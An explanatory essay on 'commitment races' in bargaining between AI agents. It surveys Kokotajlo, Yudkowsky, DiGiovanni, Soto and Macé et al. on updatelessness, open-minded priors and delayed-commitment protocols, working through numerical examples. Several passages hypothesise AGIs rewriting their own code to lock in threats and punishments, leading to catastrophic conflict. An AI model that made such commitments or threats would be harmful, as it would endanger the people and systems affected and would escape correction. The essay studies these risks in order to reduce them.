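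"First" refers to what each agent has learned, not to clock time. Suppose A can predict on Monday that B will commit on Friday to demanding 60 of the 100 units, whatever A does. A's best response is to accept 40, so B has the advantage of moving first even though it has not yet committed.

An agent can avoid A's position by committing before it thinks about its counterpart, much as Poulsen and Roos's second players did better by refusing to look. Kokotajlo sees a similar pressure to become an updateless agent, which keeps to the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. But an agent that commits this early may overlook something important.

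In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard formula for dividing things fairly. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

The two formulas can give different answers even in simple cases. Say A and B must divide 100 units of energy, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their demands add up to about 117, and each thinks the other is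 demanding more than its fair share.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. People seldom make devastating threats or carry them out, and AGIs might not either. But he points out that an AGI could make a drastic commitment simply by changing its code, and that some AGIs may be harder to retaliate against than people and less concerned about their reputations.

### Adding racers to the running example

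In the running example, *p* is the chance that the counterpart is already bound to 60 units, and *c* is the damage from conflict. Suppose a share *q* of all counterparts are racers, which are still free but will bind themselves to 60 if the agent stays free. The rest stay flexible. If the agent binds itself, there is a probability *t* that a racer sees this in time to give way. Otherwise the racer binds itself too, and the two conflict.

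An agent that waits gets 40 from bound counterparts and racers, and 50 from the rest:

40(*p* + *q*) + 50(1 − *p* − *q*).

An agent that binds itself gets

60(1 − *p* − *q*) + *q*(60*t* − *c*(1 − *t*)) − *cp*.

The table shows the results when 5% of counterparts are already bound and conflict destroys 50 units.

| Share of racers | Wait | Bind, if racers always see it in time | Bind, if racers never do | Binding is better if *t* is above |
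|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 | Any value |
| 20% | 47.5 | 54.5 | 32.5 | 68% |
| 50% | 44.5 | 54.5 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 95% | 40 | 54.5 | −50 | 86% |

When half of all counterparts are racers, committing yields 55*t* − 0.5 units, where *t* is the chance that counterparts see the commitment in time. Committing is 10 units better than waiting if they are certain to see it in time, compared with 5 units when there are no racers, but 45 units worse if they are certain to miss it. A race therefore makes it more valuable to be seen first and more dangerous to commit without knowing whether counterparts will see it. If conflict destroys 150 units instead of 50, the agent needs a 95% chance of being seen in time to justify committing.

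The opportunity to gain by binding also disappears quickly, because each racer that binds itself adds to the share of counterparts already bound. By the time 14% of counterparts are bound and 41% are still racing, the agent gains almost nothing by binding, even if every remaining racer would see its commitment, so an agent that has waited this long should keep waiting.

When two racers meet, at most one of them can see the other's commitment before binding itself. If they are equally fast, each has at most a 50% chance (*t*) of its commitment being seen in time. At 50%, with half of all counterparts racing, binding brings an average of 27 units and waiting brings 44.5, so equally fast agents should wait. If two agents both bind because each thinks its chance of being seen in time is above 82%, at least one of them is wrong.

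This changes if the demands are larger. Suppose that every binding demand, including the agent's own, is for 90, and that flexible counterparts accept the remaining 10. The shares of bound counterparts and racers are still 5% and 50%. Waiting then brings 28 units and binding brings 13 + 70*t*, so binding is better whenever *t* is above about 21%. Two equally fast racers can then both judge their chances correctly and still bind, even if more than half of their meetings end in conflict. People would often refuse such a small share, so this danger is greatest among selfish agents.

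### Whether news arrives before the counterpart moves

An agent may also be waiting for proof that its counterpart is free, so that it can then bind itself to 60 in full view. Whether this works depends on which comes first, the proof or the counterpart's own commitment. If the news has a constant chance of arriving at any moment, at rate *λ*, and a free counterpart binds itself at rate *μ*, the news comes first with probability

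*λ*/(*λ* + *μ*).

For example, if the news takes 10 days on average and a free counterpart binds itself after 30 days on average, the news comes first 75% of the time. The agent gets 60 if the news comes first and 40 if it doesn't, so it averages 55 from a free counterpart. If 5% of counterparts are already bound, its overall average is 54.25, slightly less than the 54.5 it would get by binding immediately with a commitment that everyone sees. For waiting to be better, the news must arrive a little over three times as fast as the counterpart commits.

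If each free counterpart has only a 90% chance of seeing an immediate commitment in time, the average payoff from binding drops to about 44. Waiting is then worthwhile even if the counterpart typically moves three times as fast as the news arrives. So how patient the agent should be depends heavily on how visible its commitment would be.

The counterpart may also speed up. A racer that knows an inspection is under way has a reason to bind itself before the inspection ends. If it cuts its average time from 30 days to 10, the agent's average from waiting falls from 54.25 to 49.5. Faster inspection helps the agent only if the counterpart does not speed up by as much in response. (A compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect would slow both sides down.)

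### How competition erodes the value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar race between firms, in which the irreversible step is adopting a new technology rather than making a demand. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) considered two firms that would both like to wait because the technology keeps getting cheaper. But the first to adopt it earns higher profits until the other follows.

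*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) illustrates its model with numbers that can represent two firms deciding when to buy a technology. The technology costs $100 million today, and its price falls by about 8% a year. A firm earns $3 million a year while it alone has the technology, and each firm earns $1.2 million a year once both have it. The interest rate is 2%.

The second firm does best to adopt after about 26 years, which is worth $28 million to it in today's money. If the first firm could choose its date without fear of being overtaken, it would adopt after 15 years, which would be worth $36 million. But its rival would rather adopt just before year 15 than come second, so the first firm has to move earlier still. This continues until the date reaches about year 7, when leading is worth the same $28 million as following, so the leader loses the $8 million it could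 have gained by being first.

Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation. The result holds for two firms but not always for more. *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (2013) obtains the same result in a model with uncertain returns, where firms are indifferent between competing to lead and following.

However, Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms can avoid a race and adopt late if the gain from pre-emption is small enough. In a second set of numbers from Steg, each firm already earns $0.6 million a year, which it would lose if its rival adopted first, and a sole adopter earns only $2.2 million a year. If both wait about 35 years and adopt together, each gets the equivalent of $42 million today. A firm that adopts earlier on its own gets at most $41 million, so neither gains by adopting early. But if each expects the other to race, one of them will adopt at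 about year 13, and both will get only $35 million.

An agent may also not know whether it has a rival. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, studied two potential competitors that enter at random, secret times. Each learns that the other exists only when the other moves, which ends the game. They found that this private information tends to reduce the losses from racing.

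A race to commit can do more damage in bargaining than in technology adoption. A firm that adopts second still makes a profit, and two firms that adopt at the same moment merely compete sooner than they would have liked. Two bargainers that bind themselves at the same moment may destroy the whole prize and suffer further losses.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race with a much worse possible outcome. Two powers compete to deploy AGI, and a failed deployment harms both equally. Let *V* be the value of a successful deployment, *π* the chance of success, *I* the cost of deploying and *D* the damage from failure. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects

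*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected damage is the same in both cases, so leading is better than following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* may be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, has a 50% chance of success and does 100 units of damage to each side if it fails. Leading is better than following if success is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if success is worth more than 120. Between those values, each side deploys at an expected loss because it expects the other to deploy if it doesn't. If the damage rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,020 and the lower one stays at 20.

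The damage cancels out only because the follower cannot avoid it. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds back can preserve the peace, so greater potential damage makes a first strike less attractive. The bargaining example is closer to the standoff because an agent that waits and accepts 40 avoids the conflict altogether. When conflict is more destructive, the agent therefore needs a higher chance of being seen to justify binding itself.

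As in bargaining, the incentive to race depends on what the loser receives. If the follower in Tan's example gets a quarter of the value of a successful deployment, success must be worth more than 40, rather than 20, for leading to be better.

The model compares the two sides' payoffs at the moment of deployment. Tan does not value the option to wait, leaving that for future work. The model therefore shows why a side might deploy rather than let its rival do so, but not how long either side would wait first. Tan also cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which enough uncertainty makes both rivals delay.

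### Refusing greedy demands at random

Agents race to commit to demanding 60 out of 100 because they expect others to accept the remaining 40. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a sensible agent would not reliably accept. If 10 units are at stake, he considers 5 fair and would accept a demand for 6 with a probability of just under 5/6. The greedy party then averages just under 5, slightly less than it would get by demanding 5, no matter how early it committed.

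The same rule works for any excessive demand. The table rounds the probabilities up to the break-even point.

| Demand, out of 10 | Chance of acceptance | Average for the greedy party | Average for the agent | Average loss through conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

An agent that always gave in to a demand for 6 would get 4. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the agent gets about 0.7 units less on average each time it faces such a demand. The policy is worthwhile if it deters enough counterparts from making these demands.

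How many counterparts a policy of sometimes refusing must deter depends on the damage from conflict. In the running example, with 100 units at stake and a loss of 50 from conflict, refusing just over 9% of demands for 60 makes such a demand worse for the counterpart than an even split. The agent then averages about 32 units against counterparts that still demand 60, which is 8 less than if it always conceded. Each counterpart that settles for an even split brings it 10 units more than conceding would. The policy therefore leaves the agent better off if it deters more than 45% of the counterparts that would otherwise have demanded 60.

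If two agents disagree about what is fair, each will punish the other for demands the other considers reasonable. In the earlier example, A thinks it should get 67 of the 100 units and B thinks each should get 50. Ignoring any damage beyond the loss of the prize, B accepts a demand of 67 slightly less than 75% of the time. A thinks B should get only 33, so it accepts B's demand of 50 slightly less than 67% of the time. Randomising in this way makes conflict less than certain, but a quarter to a third of their encounters still end in it. If both have already bound themselves to their demands, neither can accept, so randomising does not help.

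DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this kind of approach the Fair Policy. It would solve the problem if virtually every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopted it and agreed on what was fair, or if the agent could count on its counterpart to play its best response to the policy. DiGiovanni doubts both assumptions.

The most effective way to bargain depends on which counterparts an agent expects to meet, and two AIs may have learned from experience with different ones. They might therefore bargain differently, even if capable agents converge on the most effective way to solve many other kinds of problem. They may also have to make important bargaining decisions before they are very capable, especially in a commitment race. As DiGiovanni points out, even two agents that follow the same decision theory could model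 the dispute differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other.

The agent also cannot count on its counterpart to best-respond to its policy. It has fixed that policy regardless of what the counterpart does, so that it cannot be exploited, and the counterpart may have done the same. An agent that refuses high demands might reason that others should therefore make low ones. In the comments on the post, DiGiovanni observes that an agent committed to a high demand can likewise reason that others should accept it. The counterpart may also have committed before it could learn about the agent's policy, in which case the policy cannot have deterred it.

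These objections concern whether the policy would deter the 45% of greedy counterparts it needs to deter, not whether it would make greed unprofitable against an agent known to follow it. DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than greedy ones because more kinds of agents will accept them. He also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he disagrees with people who are confident that they always will.

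Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to limit the damage when agents disagree about what is fair. Each agent starts with the deal it considers fair, then becomes willing to accept deals that are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If a fair deal would give both sides 100, an agent might next accept 98 for itself and 99 for its counterpart, then 96 and 98. The counterpart gains nothing by insisting on more, and the two can still reach a deal that is slightly wasteful but much better than conflict.

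But one side may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without a fight, and does not think a fight would be very bad. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly has less to fear from making an aggressive demand, so Clippy may prefer to refuse. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had refused. But to check that promise, Clippy would have to know what that demand would have been, which may be harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

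### Binding without looking

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, disputes that agents have to hurry. It considers artificial superintelligences (ASIs, or AIs far more capable than people) in distant parts of the universe that can deal with each other only by simulating each other. Each must bind itself before it looks at the others' commitments, and before it has done too much computation for others to simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, because an agent can refuse to look while it works out what to demand.

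Both sides then choose their demands blindly, as in Chicken. But demands can range from very modest to very greedy, so the author thinks superintelligences would choose demands close to an even split. To keep small misjudgements from causing a disaster, the author suggests that each side commit to a measured punishment. Suppose both have committed to demanding 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other receives above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. These reductions set off further, smaller reductions, and each side ends up with 47%.

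The additional punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who had asked for only 30%. If it instead met an agent that had demanded 51%, it would still keep 49%, the same as if it had made a moderate demand. With the additional punishment, it keeps only 28%, and its counterpart keeps 9%.

The author soon became less confident. In a status note on 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working and acknowledged that an agent thinking about its own commitment might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for the other side to influence it. Three days later, the author wrote in another note that the argument might have a fatal flaw.

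The flaw involves agents that are effectively "rocks" with ultimatums, which make a fixed demand and cannot be persuaded to change it. An agent seems to gain by yielding to a rock that committed before it could know the agent would yield. The agent's policy did not influence that commitment, so yielding does not create more rocks. In the running example, conceding 40 units to a counterpart that was already bound is harmless for the same reason, but the expectation of such a concession makes racers bind themselves. If agents generally make this exception, becoming a rock without thinking about the other side is a winning strategy, and the race may begin again.

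A reader replied that refusing a rock's demand punishes the decision to become a rock, and so makes such decisions less common. The author came to think that this might better explain how commitment races end fairly, but was less certain that they do. The explanation works only if even a simple agent is influenced by the prospect of a refusal it cannot simulate in detail.

The author still thinks that the punishment rule could stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster. Larger overlaps still cause large losses. If both sides demand 60%, the rule leaves each with 20%, and if both demand two thirds, it leaves them with nothing. For the rule to work, both sides must also have adopted it before they meet, and be able to destroy measured amounts of each other's share without starting a wider fight.

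## Committing before every kind of counterpart has been thought of

The calculations so far have assumed that the agent knows every kind of counterpart it could meet and is unsure only which kind it faces. In the running example, when 5% of counterparts are already bound and conflict destroys 50 units, binding brings 54.5 units on average and waiting brings 49.5, so the agent binds. But suppose some of the counterparts it thought were flexible follow a fairness rule it has never considered, and will fight rather than accept less than half. If they make up 10% of all counterparts, binding brings only 43.5 units, while waiting still brings 49.5. Even if they make up just 5%, the agent would have done better to wait.

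Delay gives an agent time to think of kinds of counterpart it has missed. This adds to the value of waiting, but the agent can't calculate how much, because it can't assign a probability to something that hasn't occurred to it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) calls this unawareness and gives the example of someone playing a board game without knowing a crucial rule. The earlier an agent commits, the more it is likely to have missed, and a commitment race pushes it to commit early. Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry in particular that young AGIs will respond to a race by becoming updateless, which commits them to far more than a single demand.

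### Settling a whole policy at once

The standard illustration of updatelessness is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A stranger who is good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000 only if he predicts that the agent would have paid him after heads.

Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent sees no reason to pay. The stranger foresees this, so he pays the agent nothing after tails, and the agent gains zero on average. Before the toss, the same agent would gladly have bound itself to paying, since that policy is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent pays after heads without needing to bind itself, because paying was part of the policy that looked best before the toss.

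An agent that becomes updateless commits to a policy for everything it might ever observe, including every threat, offer and counterpart it may later meet, whereas Schelling's house buyer made one bet about one price. The agent chooses this policy using its prior, the beliefs it holds when it commits, and need not have thought about any of those situations individually. If one of those beliefs is badly wrong, so is every part of the policy that depends on it.

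In Chicken, an opponent can exploit a driver who is sure to respond to what they see. But if an updateless driver's policy is to go straight regardless, an opponent who predicts this will swerve. Macé and colleagues therefore expect agents known to be updateless to have an advantage in a commitment race. The advantage depends on opponents who can predict the policy better than chance and who care enough about crashing to swerve.

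### How far to let later information change a demand

Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of updateless agents, argued in February 2024 against some people's expectation that superintelligent AIs will avoid bargaining problems simply by being updateless. In his view, every agent has to decide in advance how far its actions will depend on what it learns later, and every choice has a drawback. An agent whose demand depends on what its counterpart does can always avoid a collision, but the counterpart gains a way to control it. Nobody can control an agent whose demand depends on nothing, but it will collide with any counterpart that has made the same choice.

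Many partial policies lie between these extremes. For example, an agent could let its demand depend on the size of the prize but not on the counterpart's demand.

The same choice arises for facts that an agent could work out by thinking. Suppose the stranger uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and treats an even digit as heads. An agent that calculates the digit and acts on the answer refuses to pay when the digit is even, and so loses the $450 again. Thinking about what a counterpart will probably do can have the same effect as seeing its move. This creates the pressure Kokotajlo described to commit before thinking.

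Soto argues that a counterpart could still influence an agent that learned everything before deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. If the decision did not depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would be updateless.

The best policy therefore depends on the agent's prior. Suppose counterparts can predict the agent's policy before they choose their own demands. If the agent's policy is to concede to a binding demand for 60, they will all make one, and it will get 40. If its policy is to insist on 60 itself, most will predict this and accept 40, but a few will insist on 60 regardless and fight. This is the earlier choice between a certain 40 and binding to 60, so with a loss of 50 from conflict, insisting is better if fewer than about 18% of counterparts are unyielding. An agent that puts their share at 10% will insist and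 one that puts it at 25% will concede, and neither has made a mistake in its reasoning. But if two agents that both believe the share is 10% meet, they will both insist and each will lose 50, although each expected to average a gain of 49.

Yudkowsky replied that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness, which does not mean refusing to learn or fearing information. To an updateless agent, learning means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant. Information could harm it only if someone punished it for knowing something, and Yudkowsky thinks anyone who did so would be worse off for it.

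Soto accepted the description, and said that his talk of frightened agents had been a caricature. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but it has to decide beforehand which parts of that knowledge may change its actions, and agents with different priors will decide this differently. The distinction between learning something and acting on it therefore matters less than it might seem. The two agents that insist on 60 could each read the other's policy in full before they met, and they would still fight, because neither policy lets that knowledge change the demand.

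Another participant in the discussion suggested a general rule that an agent should respond to anything it works out by thinking and be updateless only about what it observes. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that thinking and observing can be sharply separated, but his main objection was that other agents might not follow the rule. An agent that followed it could be exploited by one that had committed itself before thinking.

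Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As an AI gets better at Go, it can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. He thought bargaining with other superintelligences was more like playing a copy, since each side gets better at finding clever ways to take more as well as clever agreements. He put the chance that most superintelligences will coordinate easily from the start, without commitment races, below 50%.

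### A predictor that nobody expected

If the quality of a policy depends on the prior behind it, an agent that discovers a gap in its prior has to decide whether its old policy still binds it. Macé and colleagues study this in a version of Chicken. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first, knowing how she will respond to either move. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and −10 if they crash.

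A Normal predictor makes its best response to Alice's policy. If she would swerve on seeing it go straight, it goes straight and she gets −1. If she would go straight anyway, it swerves and she gets 0. A Crazy predictor goes straight whatever her policy is. Despite the name, it may be rational. It may have unusual preferences, or it may have committed to going straight earlier because of a principle of fairness Alice has never heard of.

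Suppose first that Alice knows about both types, and that *p* is her prior probability that the predictor is Crazy. Always going straight gives her 0 against a Normal predictor and −10 against a Crazy one, an average of −10*p*. A policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight gives her −1 against either. Always going straight is therefore better if *p* is below 10%.

An agent that updated on seeing the predictor go straight would compare −1 for swerving with −10 for crashing and swerve, whatever its prior had been. An updateless Alice with a 5% prior that the predictor is Crazy goes straight, even though only a Crazy predictor would have gone straight against her and she is now certain to crash. She does this because, under her prior, going straight averages −0.5 and swerving averages −1.

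Now suppose Alice has never thought of Crazy predictors. She plans to go straight, confident that the predictor will foresee this and swerve. It goes straight instead, and she realizes that it might be Crazy. Macé and colleagues call this awareness growth. The usual method of updating beliefs, conditioning on new evidence, can't deal with it, because Alice was certain the predictor was Normal and conditioning never lowers a probability of 100%.

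If she is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan. This makes her consistent, but leaves her relying on a prior she now knows is incomplete. The plan may even stop making sense, for instance if she discovers a rule that makes the planned action impossible.

Macé and colleagues propose that she be open-minded instead. She asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had known about both types, works out the best policy under that prior, and follows it from now on. She does not just respond to the car coming towards her, as an agent that updated would. If she decides that she should have given Crazy predictors a 5% chance, she still goes straight and crashes, but she swerves if she decides on any figure above 10%.

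But a Normal predictor can also foresee that Alice will swerve once she has thought of Crazy predictors, and if it does, it will go straight in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1 from a Normal predictor that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. The table shows her average payoff, depending on how common Crazy predictors really are and what prior she adopts when she learns of them.

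| True share of Crazy predictors | Closed-minded | Open-minded, with an accurate prior | Open-minded, with a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | −1 |

With an accurate prior, being open-minded is never worse than being closed-minded, and it is much better when Crazy predictors are common. In the last column, Alice has no reason to favour either type, so she treats them as equally likely. Macé and colleagues mention this as a simple but unrealistic example. If Crazy predictors are in fact rare, this prior makes her give way to many Normal ones for no benefit.

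Macé and colleagues also consider a compromise, in which an agent revises its policy unless doing so would let others exploit it. In this game, the compromise is the same as being closed-minded, because a Normal predictor would exploit an agent that swerves. Alice would then crash into every Crazy predictor, even after concluding that they were common enough to make never swerving a bad policy. No rule can always be both unexploitable and best from the revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer a rule that is best from the revised prior, and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

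### Whether a revisable commitment is worth less

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader, Dagon, objected that any way of revoking a commitment loses value. If Alice can back down, a normal opponent will go straight and she will have to swerve. Dagon thought the proposal gave too much weight to Crazy opponents, and that Alice should estimate at the start how common they are and use that to decide whether to commit.

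The authors replied that an open-minded agent loses nothing by the standard that matters, because it does what would have been best under the prior it should have had. When it commits, it recognises that it may have missed something, and defers to a later version of itself that has missed less. They agreed that it could guard against bad commitments by reserving some probability for all its hypotheses being wrong. In the example that opened this section, the agent would have waited if it had reserved 5% for unknown counterparts that would fight over a demand for 60. But it would have had to guess how they would behave, and unknown counterparts might as easily have been unusually willing to concede. Reserving probability also does not settle whether the agent should judge its commitment by its old beliefs or its new ones once it has thought of a specific possibility.

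Dagon is right that an agent loses something whenever Normal opponents can count on it to revise. In the table, this loss is 0.8 per encounter when 2% of predictors are Crazy and Alice's prior is 50%. The loss arises because the opponents predict perfectly. A less capable opponent might see only that Alice had committed, and swerve without realising that a new idea could change her mind. Alice would then benefit from the commitment against most Normal opponents and could still avoid crashing into Crazy ones.

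The dispute depends on how common Crazy opponents are and whether Alice can estimate this after the fact. Dagon returned to the actual mix of opponents at the end of the exchange, pointing out that a Crazy opponent is indistinguishable from a normal one that committed first. A commitment race could include many normal opponents that did so.

### Counterparts that choose what the agent thinks of

Kokotajlo raised a different worry in the same discussion. If an agent revises its prior whenever it becomes aware of a new strategy, others can commit to an outlandish demand it has never imagined, wait for it to realise that such counterparts exist, and rely on it to conclude that it should have planned to give in. Agents would then race to make such commitments, which is the problem that updatelessness was supposed to avoid.

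The authors did not see why this kind of exploitation was objectionable. If Alice had known about Crazy predictors from the start and thought them common enough, she would have planned to swerve, and Normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too, so being open-minded leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. Kokotajlo answered that people who give in to threats could say the same, since they too would have planned to give in if they had known the threat was coming. The authors replied that the cases differ because Alice's policy depends only on how likely Crazy opponents seemed before anyone moved, not on an assumption that her opponent will go straight. A threat she had already considered therefore doesn't change her policy. On their account, others have an incentive to make her aware only of things she would have wanted to know anyway.

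This answers the charge that an open-minded agent is as easy to bully as one that updates. With a revised prior of 5%, Alice goes straight at every opponent that tries to frighten her, while an agent that updates swerves every time. The reply is less convincing when others choose what to reveal to her. Suppose Alice sees a predictor go straight and decides that she should have given a prior of 15% to Crazy predictors, which go straight whatever her policy is. Swerving then gives her −1 and going straight gives an expected −1.5, so she swerves. But half of these predictors may be bluffers that turn aside at the last moment if she doesn't. If she had thought of bluffers too, she would have put the chance of a crash at 7.5% and gone straight, for an expected −0.75. A counterpart that benefits when she swerves will help her to think of Crazy predictors but not of bluffers. Alice would be better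 off knowing about both types than about neither, but she might not be better off knowing about only one.

Kokotajlo granted that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, and wanted to see how much of the problem this would solve. He also questioned whether an agent can reconstruct such a prior. To do so, it has to set aside everything it has learned by observation and keep everything it has learned by reasoning. If the two can't be separated cleanly, the prior will reflect some of what its counterparts have done. Even if they can, a counterpart may gain by influencing what the agent reasons about.

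### Where the revised prior comes from

The proposal depends on the prior that an agent ought to have had, and Macé and colleagues leave open how to find it. They borrowed the term "open-minded" from the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn, whose open-minded Bayesianism allows for hypotheses that nobody has yet formulated. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines whether such a reasoner's beliefs approach the truth. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular principle in this literature, requires the old possibilities to keep their relative probabilities when a new one appears. An agent that thought flexible counterparts were 19 times as common as bound ones would still think so after learning of a third kind.

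This principle doesn't determine how much probability the third kind should get, and whether Alice swerves depends on that probability. Critics also point out that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. If the agent learns that some developers build fixed rules of fairness into their AIs, it may reasonably conclude that other kinds of fixed demands are also more common than it had thought.

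Abram Demski gave a broader reason for revising priors in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world it doesn't yet understand, but a broad prior includes strange possibilities, and an updateless agent will keep taking them into account whatever it observes. Demski imagines a world of lizards that reward anyone whose policy in other worlds is to update. If an agent initially gives this world a 1% chance and the lizards' reward is more than about $45,000, the agent will refuse to pay the coin-tossing stranger, however much evidence it sees that it lives among humans.

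Demski also imagines a stranger who returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, he would be paying the agent $10,000 a week. An updateless agent keeps paying, and after two years it has paid more than $10,000 for the sake of a world it knows does not exist.

As one remedy, Demski considers letting every fact enter the prior after a delay. The agent would stay updateless about recent events, and so keep some of its bargaining power, but would stop acting on possibilities that it had ruled out long ago. But a counterpart that could hold out for longer than the delay could again expect the agent to adjust to its demand.

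Demski's deeper argument is that agents are often unsure which prior is right. Suppose humans want an AI to act on their own prior, but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which candidate was correct and use it, instead of sticking to a compromise between the two. Demski thinks an agent is in the same position with respect to its own prior, and so should be willing to revise it. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, someone who helped write the 2023 proposal noted that it already let an agent revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors, as well as after thinking of something new. But nobody has found a general test for when an agent should revise its prior and when it should keep it. Soto sees open-mindedness as a way of exploring which partial commitments look safest given what is now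 known about bargaining, not as an escape from his trade-off.

An open-minded agent may also not stay that way. Macé and colleagues think it would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness took too much computation, if it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or if others treated the two kinds of agent differently. The last condition is plausible in bargaining, because a counterpart may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make the policy a more effective commitment. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing when updateless agents would choose to remain as they are. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

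## Commitments that leave room to respond

An open-minded agent keeps the right to revise its whole policy. A less drastic approach is to word a single commitment so that it allows for a counterpart with an incompatible one. The test case is again two AIs that have each locked a successor into demanding 60 of 100 units. If conflict destroys 50 units on each side, both end up with −50, although either could have had 40 by conceding.

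### Demands that yield

In some bargaining models, commitments lapse by chance. An AI could instead choose when its own commitment lapses, by telling its successor to demand 60 units unless the successor verifies that the counterpart has made an incompatible commitment, and in that case to accept whatever is left. If counterparts ignore this clause, the AI gets 60 from flexible counterparts, as it would by binding itself, and 40 from bound ones, as it would by waiting. When 5% of counterparts are bound, it averages 59 units, compared with 54.5 for an unconditional demand and 49.5 for waiting.

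But counterparts may exploit the clause by demanding more, an objection DiGiovanni raises in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. The table shows the clause's value if some of the flexible counterparts do this.

| Share of flexible counterparts that exploit the clause | Agent's average if they demand 60 | Agent's average if they demand 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 |
| 10% | 57.1 | 54.3 |
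| 25% | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| All | 40 | 11.5 |

An unconditional demand is better once about 24% of flexible counterparts respond by demanding 60, or about 9% respond by demanding 90. If all of them do so, the agent gets no more than if it had made no demand. It may even do worse than if it had waited, because a counterpart that would have been content with an even split has more reason to bind itself when it faces a demand for 60.

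If both successors have the clause, both demands lapse and the two must bargain from the beginning. An AI could try to prevent exploitation by letting its successor lower its demand from 60 to no less than 50. Two such successors would settle on an even split, but either would still fight a counterpart bound to demand 60, which is the conflict the clause was supposed to prevent.

### A compulsory delay

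The Boomerang protocol applies the same escape rules to everyone. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a register run by a powerful international body, which records the order in which they arrive. The protocol has three basic rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, such as one minute.
2. Before the period ends, its author submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and opens it afterwards.
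3. This decision can depend on what another author decides only if the other commitment's period ends first.

Suppose A publishes a demand for 60, and B publishes the same demand a second later, before seeing A's. Both then learn that A was first. B can submit a decision to withdraw if A keeps its demand. A cannot make its decision depend on B's, so it decides to keep its demand. When they open the decisions, A's demand becomes binding, B's lapses, and they divide the resource 60–40.

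B could still keep its demand and hope that A withdraws. A gets 40 if it withdraws, so it should keep its demand only if it thinks B is more than about 82% likely to give way. The protocol makes B, the second agent, likely to give way by offering it a safe option. With a conditional decision, B gets 60 if A withdraws and 40 if A doesn't, and avoids conflict either way.

The remaining rules try to stop the race from moving to the end of the delay. Agents cannot shorten the delay, because each would hurry to do so first. If A could prove early that it had decided to keep its demand, B would have to withdraw, so both would hurry to prove it. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision before the deadline, including the counterpart, cancel the commitment. Submitting a decision very quickly could also hint that an agent does not intend to withdraw, so nobody may submit one until part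 of the delay has passed.

Agents still race to publish first, but losing brings 40 units, while a collision brings −50. The demands may also be poorly thought out. Suppose A and B realise during the delay that they could share the resource in a way that makes it worth 110, with 65 for A and 45 for B. A would have to withdraw its demand first, and B might then go back on the deal. Under a fourth rule, B can let A make its decision depend on B's later commitment. A can refuse this offer and hold out for a better one, so the two may run out of time.

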